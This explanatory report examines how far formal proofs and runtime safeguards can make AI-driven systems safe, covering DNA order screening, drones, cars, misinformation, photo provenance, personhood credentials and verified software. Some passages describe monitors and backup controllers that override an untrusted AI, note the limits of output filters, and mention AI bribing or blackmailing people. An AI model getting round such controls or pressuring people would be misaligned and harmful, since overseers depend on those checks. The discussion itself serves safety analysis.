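Suppose screening software misses each hazardous order with probability m, and that the misses are independent. If suppliers receive N hazardous orders, the expected number that get through is N × m, and the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − m)ᴺ

Here is the result for three miss rates, of which only the first comes from the 2025 study:

| Miss rate | 10 hazardous orders | 100 hazardous orders | 1,000 hazardous orders |
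|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

A tool that catches 97% of hazards stops most individual attempts but can't guarantee that none will get through. To keep the chance of any miss among 1,000 hazardous orders below 5%, the tool could miss no more than about 1 in 20,000. Testers would have to run about 60,000 hazardous sequences without a miss to establish that rate with 95% confidence, and the result would hold only for hazards like the ones they tested.

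The calculation leaves out deterrence. If a supplier reports the orders that the software catches, a person who places a hazardous order has a 97% chance of being reported to the authorities, which may discourage people from trying. Screening can thus reduce the number of hazardous orders as well as the share that succeed, though deterrence is much harder to measure than a miss rate.

Engineers can lower the miss rate by setting the software to flag more orders, but this causes more false alarms. Suppose 10 orders in a million are hazardous and the software wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers would then see about 10,000 harmless orders and 10 hazardous ones. If tired reviewers start to approve orders without looking closely, flagging more orders does little good.

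### Who has to screen

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national DNA screening policy that replaces the 2024 framework. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that also works on biological threats, sets out the details in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded life science researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

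The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, will write the standards, maintain the list of hazardous sequences and test the screening tools by trying to defeat them. Under the earlier framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. The change should produce much better evidence of how often the tools miss hazardous sequences, if NIST has the money for the work. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s coverage, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University calls mandatory, verified screening real progress but is unsure about the funding.

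The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may voluntarily screen everyone. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend the duty, and NTI wants Congress to merge them into one law that covers all suppliers. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes a letter in which researchers, security experts and former White House officials had called for mandatory screening in June.

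The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening rules, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026). Hopkins suggests that US requirements could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers.

Even advocates of screening aim for well short of a guarantee. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen their orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify hazardous sequences correctly in realistic tests. They also want suppliers and governments to limit what they disclose so that a malicious buyer can't tell which companies might let an order through. That secrecy conflicts with an advantage Dalrymple and colleagues see in formal guarantees, which is that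 anybody can inspect the specification. An approved list would need less secrecy, since a list of harmless sequences doesn't show an attacker which ones are dangerous.

Supplier screening is hardest with benchtop machines, because a laboratory can turn an AI-generated design into DNA without sending an order to anyone. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that a 2023 US executive order encouraged manufacturers to screen buyers of these machines. The new policy requires the machine to refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorized, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. It applies only to new machines. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back the many already in use, but do not have to.

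This rule is close to Omohundro's proposal, but it requires a screening tool's authorization instead of a biosafety board's signature. A manufacturer could try to prove that its controller never starts an unauthorized job. The proof would make the screening tool much harder to bypass through a software fault, but the machine would still synthesize any hazardous sequence the tool failed to recognize.

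## Drones and other vehicles: proving limits on motion

Modeling how a drone moves is much easier than modeling how a virus affects a body. A drone's position, speed and braking power largely determine where it can be a few seconds from now, and engineers can measure all three. They can prove that a drone will stay inside a region as long as certain conditions hold, though Dickson is right that no drone comes with a proof that it cannot crash.

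### Barrier functions

Suppose a drone is flying straight at a geofence, a virtual boundary that it must not cross. It is d meters from the fence, its speed is v, and it can brake at a rate a. A drone that is one meter from the fence and flying at 10 m/s hasn't broken the rule yet, but it is too late to stop. Braking to a halt takes v²/(2a) meters, so the useful quantity is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

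h = d − v²/(2a)

The drone's distance to the fence minus its stopping distance, called h, is a barrier function, a quantity that stays non-negative while the system is safe. While the drone brakes at full strength, both distances shrink at the same rate, so h doesn't change. A drone that starts with h at zero or above can therefore always keep h from going negative by braking.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the general condition. In every state, the machine must have some available action for which

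dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. This lets h fall quickly when there is plenty of room and more slowly as the room runs out, and stops it falling at zero. Under some technical assumptions, any controller that always meets the condition keeps the machine in the safe region, if it starts there.

Engineers can use the condition to filter an AI's commands. Suppose α(h) = h, and the drone is flying at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². At 15 meters from the fence, h is 5, so it may fall by at most 5 meters per second. At constant speed it would fall by 10 meters per second, so the drone has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. The filter raises any gentler braking command to 2.5 m/s² and leaves harder braking unchanged. At 25 meters, h is 15, so the filter lets the AI continue at constant speed.

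The filter doesn't require any proof about the AI. It works like the gatekeepers that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, but it checks an inequality many times a second instead of checking a proof certificate.

### A backup that takes over in time

The simplex design is an older way to get the same protection. An untrusted controller, which may be an AI, normally runs the machine. A simple backup controller can only do something basic, such as brake and hover. A monitor selects which one is in control. *GURU* (2026) credits the design to Sha (2001). According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it to test new controllers safely on critical systems.

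The monitor must switch while the backup can still recover, and the barrier function gives the right moment, just before h reaches zero.

A second copy of the AI would make a poor backup. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies of a learned system tend to share its design faults, so they may fail together. If the backup is simple and of a different kind, engineers can prove what it does. The trusted base then consists of the sensors, monitor, backup and motors, but not the AI.

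### A geofence with a 13-meter margin

Now take a drone with a top speed of 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s². The monitor and motors need 0.2 seconds to react, and the position reading may be wrong by up to 1 meter. The monitor must switch to the backup at a measured distance of

10²/(2 × 5) + 10 × 0.2 + 1 = 10 + 2 + 1 = 13 meters

When the reading is 13 meters, the true distance to the fence is at least 12 meters. The drone travels at most 2 meters before it starts to brake, and it can stop within the remaining 10. This proves that it never crosses the fence, whatever the AI does.

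Then a strong tailwind cuts the drone's effective braking to 4 m/s². It now needs 12.5 meters to brake to a stop, and the total distance with delay and position error included rises to 15.5 meters. In the worst case for both, the drone crosses the fence at about 4.5 m/s and stops 2.5 meters beyond it. The proof is still correct, but it assumed stronger braking than the drone had in that wind.

Engineers can choose more cautious assumptions, but they pay for them in space:

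| Assumption changed from the original | Margin needed |
|---|---|
| None | 13 m |
| Braking of 4 m/s² | 15.5 m |
| Braking of 2 m/s² | 28 m |
| Position error of up to 30 m | 42 m |
| Top speed of 20 m/s | 45 m |

The position error in the table is realistic for cities, where satellite signals reflected from buildings can throw off a drone's position estimate by tens of meters (Zongo and Wei, 2026, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*). A margin of 42 meters might be acceptable over a large farm but would leave a drone nowhere to fly in a small courtyard.

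The guarantee also has a time limit that isn't in the formula. A drone can hover at the fence only until its battery runs down, so the backup must eventually land it. A proof about the fence doesn't establish that the ground below is clear.

### Collision warnings for aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration's ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Researchers have proved a safety theorem about a model of it. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) presents this as the theorem that the aircraft never collide if the encounter begins in a state where the current advice is safe and the system issues new advice only when a formula classifies it as safe. The formula tests whether the two aircraft will stay far enough apart if the pilot follows the advice. The theorem depends on assumptions, including how quickly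 the pilot reacts.

The proof covers a model and a formula, while the real system chooses its advice from large tables that engineers computed separately. When Jeannin and colleagues compared the two in 2015, they found cases where advice from the version then in development conflicted with the theorem. The proof was still useful because it gave engineers a strict standard to check the tables against.

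The early models also restricted how the other aircraft could move. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes this restriction by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions. Allowing a wider range of behavior makes the theorem more useful, but it still doesn't cover a pilot who ignores the advice.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

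Cars have less room to maneuver than aircraft because other drivers are often only a few meters away. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They wanted a car that would never cause a crash. They did not try to prove that it would never be in one, because a car boxed in by traffic can't prevent others from hitting it.

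The rules turn ordinary good driving into mathematics. A car should keep a safe distance, not cut in recklessly, give way even to drivers who have no right to it, take care where it can't see far, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. For one car following another, the safe distance is

vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − f²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and f is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes a time t to respond, during which it may accelerate at a rate of up to a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The car in front brakes at a rate of at most B.

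If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 40 meters. With that gap, the car behind will not hit the car in front even if the front driver brakes as hard as the rule allows.

If the car in front instead hits a parked truck and stops instantly, the last term disappears and the safe distance becomes 65 meters. A car that always kept 65 meters would be safe in this case too, but in city traffic other drivers would keep moving into the gap. The proof doesn't determine which behavior by others is reasonable enough to plan for, so the people who choose the values have to decide.

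### Tests on real machines

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends safeguards of this kind as a practical complement to other methods, because complete verification of realistic learned systems still isn't feasible. Several teams have recently tried these safeguards in flight.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports on five flights of a modified F-16 fighter jet in September 2024, in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The system, Guardrails, continually calculated whether the jet could still escape by making a level 180-degree turn. As the margin for that turn shrank, Guardrails blended more of the turn into the pilot's commands. In 14 tests, the jet never crossed the geofence or left its permitted range of altitudes.

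The jet did exceed the g-force limits by fractions of a g. The model left out wind and treated the response of the jet's controls as a simple lag, when the real response was more complicated. Singletary and colleagues say that a larger margin or a better model of the controls could remove the overshoot. Fourteen successful tests alone would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 19%, so most of the confidence has to come from the theorem and from evidence that the model fits the jet. A human pilot flew the tests, but the theorem would apply equally to an AI.

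Drones with learned controllers have also flown with barrier functions. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to turn images from a depth camera into flight commands. A filter, which took less than a tenth of a millisecond on average, then corrected any command that broke the barrier condition. The drone flew through a forest at up to 7.5 m/s. But the filter calculates the distance to the nearest obstacle the camera has detected, so if the camera misses a thin branch, the filter may let through a command to fly into it.

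Some experiments avoid this problem by giving the drone information it would not have outdoors. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a drone flew around nine cylinders in a netted space. Motion-capture cameras supplied its position 240 times a second, and the cylinders' positions and sizes were known in advance.

A drone that built its own map came much closer to an accident. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) reports three flights in a hall without contact. In one of them, the barrier value briefly fell below zero, which is impossible in the ideal model. The drone's center came within 0.25 meters of an obstacle, only 3 centimeters more than the drone's radius. It didn't hit anything because the engineers had set the barrier at 0.35 meters. Ames and colleagues had already shown that the barrier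 condition also pushes a machine back toward the safe region if noise or modeling errors force it out, but this helps only if the machine hasn't already hit something.

Zongo and Wei found a less encouraging result in simulation. They took a learned controller that keeps delivery drones at least 100 meters apart by changing their speeds, and had an adversary distort the drones' position data by up to 60 meters. They then compared two safeguards, both of which first worked out the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the distorted data. One used a barrier function to override the controller's commands, which made almost no difference. The other gave the controller that situation as its input, which cut near collisions by 90%.

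The barrier filter could choose only among slowing down, holding speed and speeding up. If none of these met the condition, it chose the least bad one, so it gave no guarantee in the situations that mattered most. The safeguard that worked relied on the learned controller, and nobody had proved anything about that controller. The safeguard's 90% figure is an estimate from simulated traffic and may not hold for other controllers.

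### A drone that will harm no one

A geofence is a set of coordinates, so a drone that has its own position can obey it without recognizing anything. Suppose the rule is instead that the drone must never fly within 5 meters of a person. The barrier function is just as easy to write, but the drone now needs the position of every person nearby. The theorem would assume that the detector reports every person within 30 meters. If the detector misses one person in 10,000 and the drone passes 1,000 people a day, that assumption fails about once every ten days. To prove that the detector, usually a neural network, never misses anyone, engineers would first need a mathematical definition of what a person looks like to a camera.

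Even if a drone detected every obstacle perfectly, other people could still cause a collision. Someone on a bicycle can ride into a hovering drone, and another aircraft can hit it from above. Engineers can assume a limit on how fast people move, as the rules for cars do, but people can exceed it.

The operator's intent is harder still to put into a model of motion. A geofence applies equally to a drone carrying medicine and one carrying a grenade. The terrorists in Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario could release the virus from a crop-spraying drone at the edge of a field, without breaching its geofence, and let the wind carry it into a town. A proof that ruled this out would have to cover what is in the tank and what it does to people, which would raise all the difficulties of proving DNA harmless. The attackers could also take over the drone's computer and disable the geofence. Verified software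 of the kind that DARPA, a US military research agency, has tested on a helicopter would make that much harder.

### How companies argue that driverless cars are safe

Dickson treats self-driving cars as a good test of what formal methods can do, because lives and large investments depend on them. Passengers now ride in them every day without a proof that they won't crash, and the public case for their safety is based mainly on statistics.

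Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with an estimate for human drivers over the same distance in the same cities:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
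| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance can strongly affect such a small count, but even a long-run average of 9 crashes over this distance would be roughly 85% below the human figure. Deaths are too rare for a precise comparison, since the average US rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles implies only about three in 271 million miles.

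These are Waymo's figures about its own cars, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, found largely similar results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and finds 68% fewer of them than for human drivers. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

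The abstract of *Rise of the machines* reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often. This fits the distinction between causing a crash and being in one, because a car can control the gap in front of it much better than the gap behind. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from formal rules, if any did.

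According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, and its record combines years of driving during which the software changed. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

A crash rate also doesn't measure all harm. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue that keeping a car from crashing and keeping its riders safe are different tasks. A ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything.

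Waymo says it uses the crash data to check its performance afterward, and decides whether its cars are ready through a separate safety case, a structured argument that draws on many kinds of evidence. A proof about following distance could be one part of that argument, alongside measurements of the brakes and tests of the cameras. A law could also require proof that each drone stays inside its permitted region, given stated limits on wind, delay and position error. Engineers could provide that proof with existing methods, but they could not prove that a drone will harm no one, so a law requiring that would keep every drone from flying legally.

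## Misinformation: can the property be specified?

Engineers can prove that a drone stays inside a region because the region is a set of coordinates, but nobody has an equally exact specification of misinformation. Dickson argues that a chatbot's developers can't know what will happen to its answers. A user may post one on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so it isn't clear whose minds a world model would have to include. Dickson also doubts that misinformation has a workable definition, because true statements and real photographs can mislead when people present them out of context.

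Better models of people might eventually help with the first problem. The second problem arises earlier, because verification can't begin until someone has written down the property to prove.

### Three candidate specifications

The simplest specification is that every sentence in an answer must be true. Even with a complete record of the facts, this rule would block novels, jokes and exercises that ask students to find a mistake. It would also allow misleading answers. If a million people receive a harmless vaccine and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in any given month, about 1,000 will die within a month of the injection. If a chatbot reported only those deaths, every sentence would be true, but many readers would conclude that the vaccine is dangerous.

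Another candidate property is that every claim has a source. A program can check part of this by confirming that a quoted passage appears in a document on an approved list, but that shows only that somebody else made the claim. If any website can be on the list, a liar can publish a falsehood and then cite it. Limiting the list to established publishers still lets their errors pass the check, and it excludes eyewitness accounts that could correct them. Most answers also paraphrase their sources, so the program would have to check whether the source supports the paraphrase.

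A third candidate property addresses the harm directly by requiring that no reader's beliefs become less accurate. Even good information can violate this requirement, because it improves beliefs on average but not every time. Suppose a reader thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 50%, and a reliable forecast puts it at 90%. It stays dry on one in ten such days, and a reader who trusted the forecast then ends up further from the truth.

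Requiring an improvement only on average would fix this, but someone would then have to decide which readers and beliefs to count. An answer that teaches a million people a little history and persuades ten to stop taking insulin might raise average accuracy. Verification would also require predicting how each reader will react and knowing the truth about whatever is in dispute.

Partial reposting is a problem for all three. "It is false that the vaccine contains microchips" is true, but anyone can delete the first four words and post the rest, which is false. If the specification also required every fragment of an answer to be true, the chatbot could never quote a falsehood to deny it.

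A chatbot that refuses every question satisfies all three specifications. More useful guarantees are possible for narrow subjects. A railway could prove that its chatbot displays only departure times that match the timetable, because the timetable defines which times are correct.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

A 2024 study in *Science* by Allen, Watts and Rand suggests that misleading content that fact-checkers do not flag can matter more than outright falsehoods. The researchers estimated how stories on Facebook affected Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine in the first three months of 2021. In randomized experiments, described in MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), thousands of people saw headlines from 130 vaccine stories and reported whether they intended to get vaccinated. The researchers could reliably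 predict a headline's effect from how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms health.

The researchers then used ratings from a separate group of people and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that were widely viewed on Facebook. They combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the paper, gives the main results:

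| Type of link | Views | Estimated change in vaccination intentions per US user |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as misinformation | 8.7 million | −0.05 percentage points |
| Skeptical of vaccines but not flagged | Hundreds of millions | −2.28 percentage points |

A flagged link did more damage per view than an unflagged one, but few people saw the flagged links. The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline don't open the story.

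By these figures, a filter that removed every flagged link would have prevented only about 2% of the combined effect. A rule that also removed the *Tribune* story would have suppressed legitimate news, because federal health officials were investigating the death. If they had found that the vaccine caused the death, the same headline would have been a useful warning.

The numbers are less certain than they look in the table. People told the researchers what they intended to do, which may differ from what they did, and the software predicted the effect of about 99% of the links. Some unflagged stories may also have been false. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes from other experiments that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions, which is compatible with the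 Facebook estimate. A change of 2.28 percentage points is small for one person, but among 233 million users it amounts to about 5.3 million people. The study's own exploratory estimate is that up to 3 million more Americans might have gotten vaccinated without the skeptical content.

### Agreement about chatbots

Ammann excludes chatbots from the approach because natural language is too open a domain, so defenders and critics of guaranteed safe AI largely agree about them. Tegmark and Omohundro went further in their 2023 paper, calling for proof that an AGI "never lies". But a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, so an AI could mislead people without lying, as the *Tribune* headline did.

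A company can still train a separate program to screen a chatbot's answers without formally defining harm. However, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient filter outside a model can be guaranteed to catch all harmful output. The paper adds that a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize, but the three failed specifications suggest that misleading text is not easy to recognize. A filter may still catch most of the harmful answers in a test, and the results can be used to estimate its miss rate.

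### Proving where a photograph came from

Tegmark and Omohundro propose guarding against persuasive bots by requiring senders to prove they are human. This doesn't depend on a definition of misinformation because it checks the sender rather than the message, much as Omohundro's approved list makes it possible to check a machine instead of answering a question about biology.

Signed provenance records do something similar for photographs and other files. A camera or editing program signs the file and a record of how it was made, using the same kind of cryptographic signature that Omohundro suggested for approved DNA sequences. If the cryptography is secure, a valid signature establishes that somebody with access to the secret key signed exactly this content, but not that the content is accurate.

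The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which over 500 companies have joined, according to 9to5Mac. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced that Google's Pixel 10 phones would attach these records to every photo taken with the built-in camera app, which had earned the standard's highest security rating. TikTok joined the coalition's steering committee in July 2026 (*TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, The News International, 2026).

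The highest rating did not prevent forgery. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-generated image that passed verification as an unedited Pixel photo. The trusted base for a signed photo includes whatever controls which data the key signs, so a forger can attack that instead of breaking the cryptography.

Apple reduced that part of the trusted base in September 2026 with Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains how it works:

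1. Each camera sensor generates its own secret key in the factory and never releases it.
2. When someone takes a photo, the sensor signs the raw data before they leave the hardware. The signed data include the earliest time at which the photo could have been taken.
3. The phone's security chip signs details such as zoom and exposure, and the phone soon adds a latest possible time.
4. If the owner wants to publish the photo, Apple's servers check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable image and sign the result.

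Apple also runs an AI model that estimates whether the raw data look like the output of a real Apple sensor. Unlike the signature check, which gives a yes or no, this check gives only a probability. If a sensor's photos drift too far from what the hardware should produce, Apple can revoke all of them.

Even a perfect sensor signature shows only what light reached the sensor. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers immediately asked about photographs of a screen. A camera pointed at an AI-generated picture would still produce an accurate signature for what it recorded. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether the fraud model checks for such photographs.

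Signatures help detect some photos used out of context. If someone reposts a picture of an old flood as news of today's storm, the signed time shows that the picture is old. But a signed photo of a long line outside a polling station has a valid signature whether the caption is about high turnout or about officials turning voters away.

A missing signature is also hard to interpret, because people can remove the record. Android Authority found this easy to do with a photo from a Pixel 10. A missing signature is stronger evidence that a photo is fake when more genuine photos are signed. Suppose 5% of genuine photos are signed and no fakes are. A fake photo is then only about 1.05 times as likely to be unsigned as a genuine one (1 ÷ 0.95). If 95% of genuine photos were signed, it would be 20 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.05). Viewers would then have good reason to suspect unsigned photos, including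 those from people with older cameras or a reason to hide their identity.

*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A filmmaker wants to send a reporter footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name and email address when she installed it. Phone makers Google and Apple have tried to avoid this problem. Google's design prevents anyone from linking a person's photos to each other, and Apple puts the same signature on every finished Reference Image. According to InfoQ, developers objected that Apple's promise of anonymity depends on its own cloud service.

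Other rules require labels on AI output instead of signatures on genuine photos. Masnick reports that European Union transparency rules led Anthropic to add watermarks to AI-generated text. A watermark can show that someone used AI, but not whether the text is true. It would appear on an accurate letter that an immigrant wrote with AI help but not on a lie typed by hand.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

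A personhood credential is a digital token that lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer first checks that the applicant is human and doesn't already have a credential, for example by inspecting a passport or scanning an iris. The applicant's phone stores the credential. When the applicant later opens an account, the phone sends the website a zero-knowledge proof that the credential is valid, which reveals nothing else about it.

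The phone also sends a code calculated from the credential and the website's name. The code is always the same for one person on one website, so the website can reject a second account. It differs between websites, so they can't use it to track the person. If the cryptography and the software are sound, the system has a precise property:

A person or group with k credentials can open at most k accounts on a website that allows one account per credential.

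This property contains no definition of truth or harm, and engineers could try to prove that the software satisfies it. However, it only limits the number of accounts and doesn't establish who or what writes the posts. The owner of a credential can open an account and let an AI run it. People can also sell or lend their credentials, or have them stolen. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people. One person could also exceed the limit if issuers make mistakes, or if a website accepts several issuers and the person can get a credential from each.

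The credentials would still make large bot armies more expensive. An operator who wanted 100,000 accounts and could buy credentials for $20 each would have to spend $2 million and find 100,000 people willing to sell, which might deter a spammer but not a government.

World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, issues credentials of this kind after an iris scan. It opened to users in the United States in May 2025. A website gets the full benefit only if it requires a credential for every account, which would shut out people who can't get one or don't trust the issuer. If it only labels the accounts that have one, bots can keep posting without the label. Neither policy would have stopped the *Tribune* headline, because a real newspaper published it.

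## Software: what has been proved and how far AI has cut the cost

Proofs are easiest to get for rules about software alone, such as "at most k accounts for k credentials". A program's text determines what the program does on an ideal machine, so nobody has to first model something outside it, such as a virus or a voter. Software is therefore the best test of Dickson's fourth limitation, that AI will help too late, especially with models and specifications.

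### Twenty person-years for one kernel

The best-known verified program is the seL4 kernel. A kernel controls which programs can use which memory and devices, so one fault in it can expose everything else on the machine. The 2009 version had about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers proved functional correctness, which means, as Tolmach and Klaus explain, that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. They wrote an abstract description of each kernel operation, then proved that the description allows everything the C code can do. They later proved security properties, including that a program can't alter memory without permission.

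*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about two lines of verified C per person per working day. At the same rate, a million-line program would take 1,000 engineers more than two years. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, cites the developers' retrospective, which found that the proofs took about ten times as long as designing and writing the kernel.

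DARPA tested this kind of software against hackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which began in 2012, rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Hired hackers had easily taken over the original quadcopter. They then spent weeks attacking the rebuilt version, with access to its source code, and failed to break in. On Little Bird, where seL4 kept the programs apart, the organizers gave the hackers control of the camera software. The hackers could crash that software but couldn't reach the flight controls.

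One would expect this result from a proof of separation. The proof does not stop an intruder who uses the camera to send false pictures to the ground, or one who steals the operator's password and gives valid orders. The trials were also only tests, run by one group of attackers over a limited time.

Other researchers have found bugs at the edges of verified systems. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three distributed systems (programs that run on several computers at once) whose developers had proved them correct. Some of the bugs could crash a server or make it return wrong answers. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were in the thin layers of unverified code that connected the systems to their surroundings, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools. The memory error beneath the compression library with Lean proofs was also outside what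 the proofs covered, and attackers can use a proof's list of assumptions to decide where to look for such bugs.

### Cheaper proofs

Engineers tried to automate proofs long before language models. Langley describes F\*, a programming language that passes its proof obligations to an automatic solver. The solver handles simple cases, but it is easy to write something that keeps it running for hours, and regular users develop an intuition for what it will accept.

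Language models suit writing proofs because, as Kleppmann notes, the checker rejects any invalid proof they write. Langley adds that once the statement being proved is right, the proof in theory only has to exist, not be elegant. In practice, a badly built proof can exhaust the checker's memory and take a lot of work to repair each time the code changes.

An early report, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, found that Anthropic's coding agent could finish many complex proof steps but needed an expert to act as its project manager. In a later report, *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, category.xyz's engineers describe spending four person-weeks in July 2025 proving by hand that any transaction their blockchain accepts can pay its fees. They now say they would not be surprised if AI agents could do more than 95% of that proof. This is an informed guess, which they did not check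 by rerunning the work.

The clearest measurement of speed comes from mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own and wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had begun a multi-year effort toward the same goal in 2024. Claude's proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. It is 65 times as long as the original seL4 proof, although length is a poor guide to difficulty.

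Fermat's Last Theorem was an unusually convenient target because its statement fits on one line and mathematicians had agreed on that statement for centuries. Software seldom has a specification that is both so short and so widely agreed on.

### 123 libraries

Anthropic and the verification startup Theorem found that software tests supply many ready-made statements to prove. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each library in the project has small test programs that accept any string of bytes and pass it to the library's code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 of these libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's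 No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs.

Turning such a test into a theorem takes little extra specification. The test program already accepts any input, and the testers already know what counts as a failure. The theorem extends the claim from the inputs someone has tried to all of them:

For every input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

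A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory a program is supposed to use. Attackers often exploit such errors to take over a machine. An assertion is a check that programmers write into their code to catch situations they believe are impossible.

Fuzzers do better than purely random tests because they favor inputs that reach new parts of the code. But they can still miss a rare fault for years. Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and had to patch some libraries before it could finish the proofs.

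The theorem has several conditions, and each leaves something out:

| Condition | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|
| It covers the listed test programs | Library functions that those programs never call |
| The input is under 64 MB | Larger files |
| The program runs in a single thread | Faults that depend on the timing of parallel threads |
| The code is compiled for RISC-V processors and uses musl | The versions that most people run |
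| Linux and the processor behave as modeled | Faults in the real kernel or hardware |
| The property is normal exit | Wrong answers and leaked data |

RISC-V is an open processor design, and musl is a small version of the standard library that C programs rely on. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a larger standard library, glibc, as Anthropic points out. The proof covers the machine instructions in one compiled file, so it does not apply to a file compiled for a different processor. But once the maintainers accept a patch, the bug disappears from every version compiled from the new source code, for any processor.

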